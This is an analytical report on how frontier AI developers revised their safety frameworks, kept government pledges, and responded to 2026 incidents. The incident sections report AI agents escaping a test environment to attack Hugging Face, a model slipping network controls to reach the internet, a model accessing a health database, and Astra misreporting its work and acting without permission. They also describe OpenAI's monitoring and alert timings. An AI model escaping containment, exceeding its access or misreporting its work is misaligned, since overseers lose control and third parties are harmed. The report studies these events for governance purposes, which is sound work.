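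Williams and Freund also warn that a Risk Report that admits an unacceptable risk and justifies the release anyway will not cause the same reaction as releasing a dangerous model in breach of a pause commitment, which would have caused a scandal and perhaps brought in regulators. Companies that copied Anthropic's framework might now weaken theirs without copying the new reports. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain level. They add that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it does.

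A fourth option was to leave the commitment in place until the exception was needed. Karnofsky has said this would not obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to change the policy early because preparing for standards he thought unreachable was distorting the company's safety work.

### The policy since February 2026

Four smaller revisions followed in under five months. Version 3.2, in April, strengthened outside control by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an external review and requiring the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose where it had cut material from a Risk Report. But it also narrowed guaranteed access to the complete text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

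Anthropic has repeatedly redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 of its safety framework set it at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that suggests further acceleration. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally tripled in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the pace would mean a gain of roughly 81-fold in a year. AI tools that only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed would not count.

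Anthropic says the idea is hard to put into practice, which is believable. But the definition matters because the same threshold determines which models are "highly capable", and therefore when external review becomes compulsory and when the two promises to delay apply. If an AI transformed Anthropic's research without doubling the pace of progress, the review requirement and both promises might not take effect.

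So far, Anthropic has done more than the text requires. It published its second *Risk Report* (2026) in August, within the six-month limit, and included an unreleased model as well as the public ones. METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The Roadmap has also produced results, though some goals were easy. By April, Anthropic had met one goal by launching the research projects it had planned. A harder goal was to find jailbreaks of its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. By its own assessment, Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

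In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and promised not to use any new frontier model for research on future models during the first 14 days after training, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. Version 3.4 of its safety framework did not specifically require either step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must now go slowly enough to steer safely. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but it is much smaller than the open-ended pause commitment of 2023, and Anthropic chose its length.

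### OpenAI's clause on riskier competitors

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a substantial revision in April 2025. The first version graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

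OpenAI's revision reduced the grades to the two that trigger action, High and Critical. It removed persuasion, which OpenAI now handles through its rules for users and model behaviour, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research subjects. It added AI self-improvement as a full category. OpenAI presented the changes as a way to concentrate on severe risks it could measure.

The revision also lets OpenAI relax its requirements in an area where another developer has released a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

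This was tighter than the exception in Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic could act when a competitor was merely on track to pass a threshold, and its policy set no minimum for its own safeguards. OpenAI's minimum is only as good as the competitor's safeguards. If the competitor has almost none, OpenAI could keep very few and still satisfy that condition. OpenAI would then be constrained mainly by the requirement not to increase overall risk, and it makes that assessment itself.

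### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. In the February version, it recommended a level of security for each capability threshold and added an approach to models that might deceive their developers. It described the safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic's division between company plans and industry recommendations in 2026 was therefore less new than the reaction to it suggested.

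Google's September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some large internal deployments. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion, a closely related risk, from its framework. Google issued another version in 2026.

Meta's February 2025 framework doesn't need a separate clause on competitors because its thresholds already include a comparison with their models. A model reaches the most serious threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's might not count as uniquely enabling it. Anthropic had excluded this comparison in 2023.

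xAI issued a draft framework for future models in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. The revision, published in August, was more concrete and set numerical limits for deployment, which few frameworks do. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can easily check these limits if xAI publishes the results, but a model could lie in nearly half of the MASK cases and still pass.

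### Which revisions were stronger and which were weaker

The table classifies the main revisions by comparing each version with the one before it. The last column combines the developers' stated reasons with what the timing and wording suggest.

| Revision | Direction | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 (October 2024) | Weaker on pausing and fixed tests, stronger on internal reporting | Learning, competition |
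| Anthropic 2.1 (March 2025) | Stronger on thresholds, weaker on planning ahead | Learning |
| Anthropic 2.2 (May 2025) | Weaker on insiders | New view of the threat, possibly cost |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | Changed in kind: fewer binding limits, more disclosure | Competition, cost, learning |
| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Mostly stronger on oversight, with a narrower research threshold | Learning |
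| OpenAI (April 2025) | Mixed: clearer triggers, fewer risks, new exception | Learning, competition |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | More detailed, but openly conditional on others | Learning, competition |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Stronger | Learning |
| xAI (August 2025) | Stronger, from a low base | Completing a draft |

Learning explains changes in both directions, because companies found out from experience which risks they had missed and which of their rules they could not follow. Where the effect of competition can be identified, it made the frameworks weaker or more conditional, except in Anthropic's promise to match a competitor's better safeguard. That promise uses competition to raise standards, but it applies only when matching the safeguard would not be too burdensome.

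## How far developers kept their pledges to governments

A developer that rewrites its own framework is accountable mainly to itself, but many companies have also made pledges to governments. Signatories to a pledge accept much the same text, so researchers can compare how well each company kept it.

### Scoring the 2023 White House pledges

Seven companies made eight pledges to the White House about testing, security and openness in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on the same issues came into force.

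*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to study risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The researchers searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two of them scored all 16 companies independently, and the whole team settled any disagreements.

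The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%.

| Pledge | Average | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies without such products passed automatically |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
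| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had suitable agreements with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the pledge listed |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

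The last figure is slightly uncertain because Wang and colleagues report 17% in their summary but 23% in their detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list as scoring zero in one place and give full marks in another.

### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero means the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never agreed to publish anything about their compliance. A company could protect its model weights well and keep quiet about it, because a detailed description might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without harm. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, say they have a secure research environment and control access to it.

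Some companies also scored zero on a promise that hardly applied to them. The White House obtained nearly the same promises from every company, including some that mostly do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. The scoring treated such cases unevenly, since a company with no audio or image models automatically passed the indicators on marking AI-generated content, while a company with few weights could still get zero for security. Even without those automatic passes, the eight companies that did make audio or image models averaged 84% for marking content, higher than the result for any other pledge.

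A positive score can also mislead. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 judgements, partly because the promises were vague. OpenAI leads Anthropic by a single indicator, so the order of the top two means very little.

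The poor result on rewards for reporting flaws is harder to excuse than the one on weight security. Weight security is both expensive and secret, so its low score could reflect either neglect or discretion. A reward programme works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that has one has every reason to announce it, yet half of the companies scored zero. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which is also advertising. Companies seem to have done best when a promise helped them sell a product or matched an existing industry standard, and worse when it required expensive specialists or invited criticism.

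### Whether the pledges changed anything

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. Researchers studying Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, also had trouble separating the effect of joining from differences that already existed between companies. Without comparable scores from before July 2023, nobody can tell how much the AI companies improved because they signed.

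It was also uncertain whether developers would keep their pledges under a new administration. In November 2024, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under President Trump. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told Sanger (2026) that the Biden administration had known from the start that they would not be enough. The administration followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked.

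### Where other scorers disagree

*MIT Technology Review* had used a different method a few months earlier, asking the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied. According to FedScoop, the magazine found progress on cybersecurity and insider threats but wanted more work on public reporting. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that public reporting was one of the stronger areas and that, among those seven companies, only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats.

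The difference in method may explain much of this. A company can tell a journalist that it has improved its security without publishing anything an outside scorer could count. It can also earn several points for reporting on a model even if an expert would find the report thin. Neither team inspected a company, so both relied on the companies' own accounts for the promises that are hardest to observe.

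Other raters judge the quality of a company's safety practices, which is a harder test than whether it kept its promises. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could have improved considerably by copying each other. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has a panel of experts grade companies using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. In its December 2025 index, no company received more than a C+, and Meta, which had scored 67% on the White House pledges, received a D.

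These low marks are compatible with OpenAI's 83% because the 2023 pledges contained few precise requirements. A company could keep most of them and still have a framework that would not meet nuclear engineering standards.

### The Seoul commitments

The sixteen developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised better risk management, more accountability and more openness to outsiders. Their most concrete promise, which anyone can check, was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then. METR's December 2025 comparison includes frameworks from ten of the sixteen, along with two from other companies.

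The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Their record on this promise looks weaker, since METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks. The promise is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a similar commitment from its framework. The Seoul commitments seem to have been fairly effective in getting companies to publish frameworks, but much less effective in determining what the frameworks contained.

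### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

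The internal controls, the first of the Accord's four layers of control, have the widest scope. They must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, as several did earlier in 2026. The internal team and the external auditor check whether these controls work, and the board committee ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

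The 2023 pledges included no way to monitor how companies carried them out, so the external auditor and the board committee are an improvement. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that sign them, and open to public verification. The Accord suits its signatories fairly well, because its duties concern companies that train or deploy frontier models. It does worse on precision, because it requires "robust" controls without defining the term.

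The Accord is weakest on public verification. According to an analysis on Mondaq, companies do not have to publish the audits, and the Accord does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. An outsider who repeated Wang and colleagues' exercise could confirm that a company had hired an auditor but might learn nothing about what the auditor found.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards the freedom to choose an auditor as a strength because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing. It objects that a new developer that has not signed could ignore the standard, at least until courts came to treat it as normal practice. It also objects that the government's powers, unlike the companies' duties, are not explicit, so a company cannot tell whether a good audit would protect it from legal action. In Cato's view, officials could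 then punish companies with little need to justify doing so.

Accounts differ on how far the external checks go. Sanger reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces wording that refers only to an "independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor who visits once a year would satisfy that wording but see much less than an expert who works inside the company.

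The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which carries antitrust risk. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The companies have set dates for most of the remaining work. Besides the deadlines for hiring auditors and setting minimum standards, they agreed on December 3, 2026, to form an internal team and announce a process for putting controls in place by the end of the year, according to Reuters. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027. OpenAI had already given four outside evaluators access to its systems in November. None of the new deadlines had passed by early December, so it was too early to say whether the companies would meet them. Deadlines make failure easier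 to see, as they did for the European carmakers, but the carmakers also had an agreed measure of success.

### Punishing a broken promise as deception

The Cato Institute argues that publishing the voluntary commitments could let the Federal Trade Commission punish companies that break them, because the agency enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. The government could then enforce the commitments without a new statute, even if they contain no penalties.

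Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's test for deception in connection with a proposal on the accuracy of AI systems. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and it must be material, which means that it matters to the consumer's decision.

If a company tells customers that an independent auditor approved its controls when the auditor found serious faults, the FTC would have a plausible case, because the statement is false and could well matter to a customer choosing between two models. A case over a promise of "robust" controls would be harder to make, because the company could argue that its controls were robust. The FTC could also find it difficult to prove materiality for the most severe risks, since someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may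 never have considered how well the company protects its model weights.

Openly revising a pledge is even harder to punish. If a company announces that it will no longer hire an auditor, it has broken its promise, but it has not misled anyone about what it will do next. The FTC could argue that earlier customers relied on the promise, or that the company never meant to keep it. The Accord helps the agency somewhat, since the signatories declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Still, deception law mainly requires companies to be truthful about their safety practices, and leaves them largely free to weaken those practices if they do so openly. It may also encourage them to make vaguer promises.

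### The FTC's investigation

The FTC's investigation of AI companies became public on September 30, the day after the Accord was signed, but CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency had begun it that summer. An official confirmed to ABC News that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that it also covers METR.

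On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic information demands of more than 50 pages each. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. By early November, it had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony.

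The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But neither the agency nor the reporting has linked the investigation to the 2023 pledges or to the Accord, so enforcing those promises as public statements remains untested. State governments can also use consumer protection law. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, arguing that ChatGPT harms minors, but that claim is separate from promises about frontier risks.

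The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has previously taken a narrow view of the agency's powers over AI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that two years earlier Ferguson had opposed the FTC's settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Ferguson argued that the FTC should not penalise a developer for making a general tool that other people might misuse. That objection concerned unfair practices and would not prevent a case against a company for its own false statements. More recently, he and Trump have said they will strictly enforce existing law against bad conduct, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

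Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that coordinates federal AI policy and consults the companies. His double role could make the threat of enforcement more credible, because he hears the companies' promises and can also investigate them. It could equally lead companies to suspect that enforcement depends on their relations with the administration.

### The international declaration of November 2026

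In November 2026, companies and governments made more non-binding promises in a declaration led by France. Global News reported that its first supporters included Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. They agreed to work on a common approach to managing risk, on the responsibility of everyone involved in AI, and on early warnings of serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI systems.

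Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up. Even so, the public collection of risk assessments that the signatories plan could help outsiders judge the companies, because its standard format would let readers compare different models. Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of documents for this kind of information, and often found none. But the collection will hold only non-sensitive material, so it will probably reveal little about the security of model weights.

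## What developers changed after the incidents of 2026, alone and together

In July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI's models left the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but OpenAI had lost control of its models during a test. No American statute specified which safeguards it should add afterwards, so the responses of OpenAI and its competitors are more direct evidence about voluntary revision than the wording of a pledge.

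### OpenAI's first pause

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it restart. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

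OpenAI used the time to better isolate its training systems and extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training and internal use of models with tools. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot show that a serious alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. Under these targets, a misbehaving model could keep working for about an hour before staff pause it.

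The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure. It described the two-week pause publicly on August 18, after the pause had ended, so a competitor willing to match it could have done so in time only if OpenAI had told it privately. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing predicts this problem of hidden conduct.

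OpenAI's framework did not clearly require this pause. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, as High for cyber capability, and at that level the framework's conditions mainly concern deployment. The attack happened during the company's own research, without a malicious user. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond the framework.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

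By then there was a second reason to slow down. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the July attack, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

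OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before. It told a news outlet first, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports, and paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework did apply in this case, because it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

By September 1, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built decoy tests based on the July attack to see whether a model would attack surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced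 cyber abilities to a group of testers.

This is close to how a safety framework is supposed to work. But the decision that the model was safe to release came less than four weeks after the first warning, and OpenAI made that decision itself. The decoy tests are encouraging, although a model that recognised them as tests might also have behaved well.

### The September breach and the shelved release

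On September 20, a research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. In August, OpenAI had described controls meant to prevent any single compromised component from opening a route to the internet. But a flaw in the network configuration was apparently enough to let the model through, just over three weeks after the company restarted its largest run.

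OpenAI disclosed this halt within about a week, sooner than it had disclosed the first one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI later said that the halt had hurt its competitive position and that it had gone ahead with it without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. More incidents may come to light. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing, and that one experimental model had accessed an Australian health system's database.

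On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Astra was not one of the models whose training the company had halted. It was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

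The decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it looks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman called it part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work, so safety and commercial interest largely coincided here. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. The two halts in training are better evidence of what OpenAI will give up, because the danger in those cases was mostly to other people.

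### The requirements OpenAI had adopted by November

By November, OpenAI had turned several emergency measures into standing requirements. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training should take place without live internet access, given the current state of alignment and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment so that staff can find its weaknesses. The company can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, so most of the delay in an emergency would now come from deciding whether to give that order.

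OpenAI also wants its researchers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. For AI training, OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. Its guidelines provide for written dissents and approval by three senior leaders, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management. He would also count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

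These requirements are considerably stricter than those OpenAI had before July, but they are easy to relax. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decision that a model's protections are sufficient, and OpenAI can change the rules when it thinks the science has improved. That flexibility helped OpenAI rebuild its procedures within weeks in August, but it would equally help a company that had fallen behind relax its rules to catch up.

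### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, based on its own assessment of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security flaws in important software. Outsiders learned of the restriction from Anthropic.

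About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model in the meantime, but the net cost is hard to estimate because an exclusive model can attract large customers and good publicity. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, cites an April analysis in ProMarket arguing that AI firms have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. The danger in this case was real, though perhaps smaller than it sounded. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was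 unclear.

OpenAI and Google also began reserving their most capable cyber models for vetted users. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* says the three companies reached this conclusion independently. If so, a safety practice spread through much of the industry in a few months without a law or an agreement, as Wildeford's account of voluntary practice would predict. It probably spread easily because a company can still sell a restricted model to banks and security firms.

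| Decision | Trigger | Known cost | How outsiders learned | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | Attack on Hugging Face | Delayed research; about 20% more computing for monitored work | Company post on August 18 | Two weeks; until August 28 for the largest run |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Delays to parts of development and release | Company post and Axios, same day | Under four weeks until cleared for release |
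| OpenAI halts its most capable models | Research model reached the internet | Competitive disadvantage, by its own account | Company statement within about a week | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | One planned release | Interview with *The Wall Street Journal* | Permanent, but a later version followed in November |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | General sales for about two months | Company announcement | April to June |

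In every case the company decided when it was safe to continue, and it also supplied most of the information about the cost. OpenAI had reasons to act besides caution. The FTC had begun its investigation that summer, and another attack on an outsider would have been very damaging. The response shows that developers can revise their practices quickly under pressure, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without a recent accident.

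### Amodei's plan for slowing down together

On September 12, Amodei proposed that the industry deliberately slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the attack, but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He offered this as a personal worry and did not derive the figures.

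He also explained why he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them for longer. Current models are advanced enough to study, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

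1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working alongside their staff in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.
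2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

For the second step, companies could agree that a model with a certain ability must pass certain alignment tests before they develop it further. Holland & Knight adds that the limits could apply to computing power, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted laws but, because laws take time, thought companies should set voluntary standards at the same time.

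Other chief executives replied the same day. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Their replies contained no speed limit or date.

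Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This much narrower idea would help against criminals who use a released model, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during OpenAI's internal research.

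President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. Chinese state media objected that Amodei wanted to widen America's lead, and *China Daily* added that a global safety framework without China was not quite global, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The Chinese criticism was partly fair, since Amodei had called for cooperation while supporting restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.

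### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Developers have made the most progress on the first step, probably because a company can take it alone. By October 15, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

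Publication was the hardest point to settle. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation with more limited access, still needs permission to publish.

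This is an improvement on the nuclear industry's inspectors, who keep their grades confidential. If METR publishes promptly, rivals could see whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. However, Anthropic chooses its evaluators and can presumably end the arrangement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the access but says the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. Evaluators often need the information a company most wants to protect to judge the risk.

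### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Amodei's second step raises an antitrust problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. But they treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. A joint promise to develop models more slowly could be treated the same way.

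The risk depends on how the companies arrange their pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions in *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, assesses how the law might treat them:

- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and so little legal risk.
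- If the companies sign a pact to pause, a court may well treat it as an illegal restriction of output.
- If each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who decides when they must pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- If a statute requires the pause, the antitrust problem largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

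An effective pact needs clear commitments, notice to the other members, verification and consequences for cheating. Felstead observes that all of these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Vague promises are therefore legally safest for the companies, but the models and the chemical industry's experience suggest that they are the least effective.

Good intentions may not do much to protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that it had banned competitive bidding among its members because cheap engineering would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought their products, but it could take years of litigation to find out.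 Successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

### What existing law already allows

Companies have more freedom to exchange safety information. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An analysis on Mondaq describes that statement as a useful model for AI companies that want to warn each other about model weaknesses, malicious users or incidents. The statement does not necessarily cover talks about release dates, investment in training or the pace of development.

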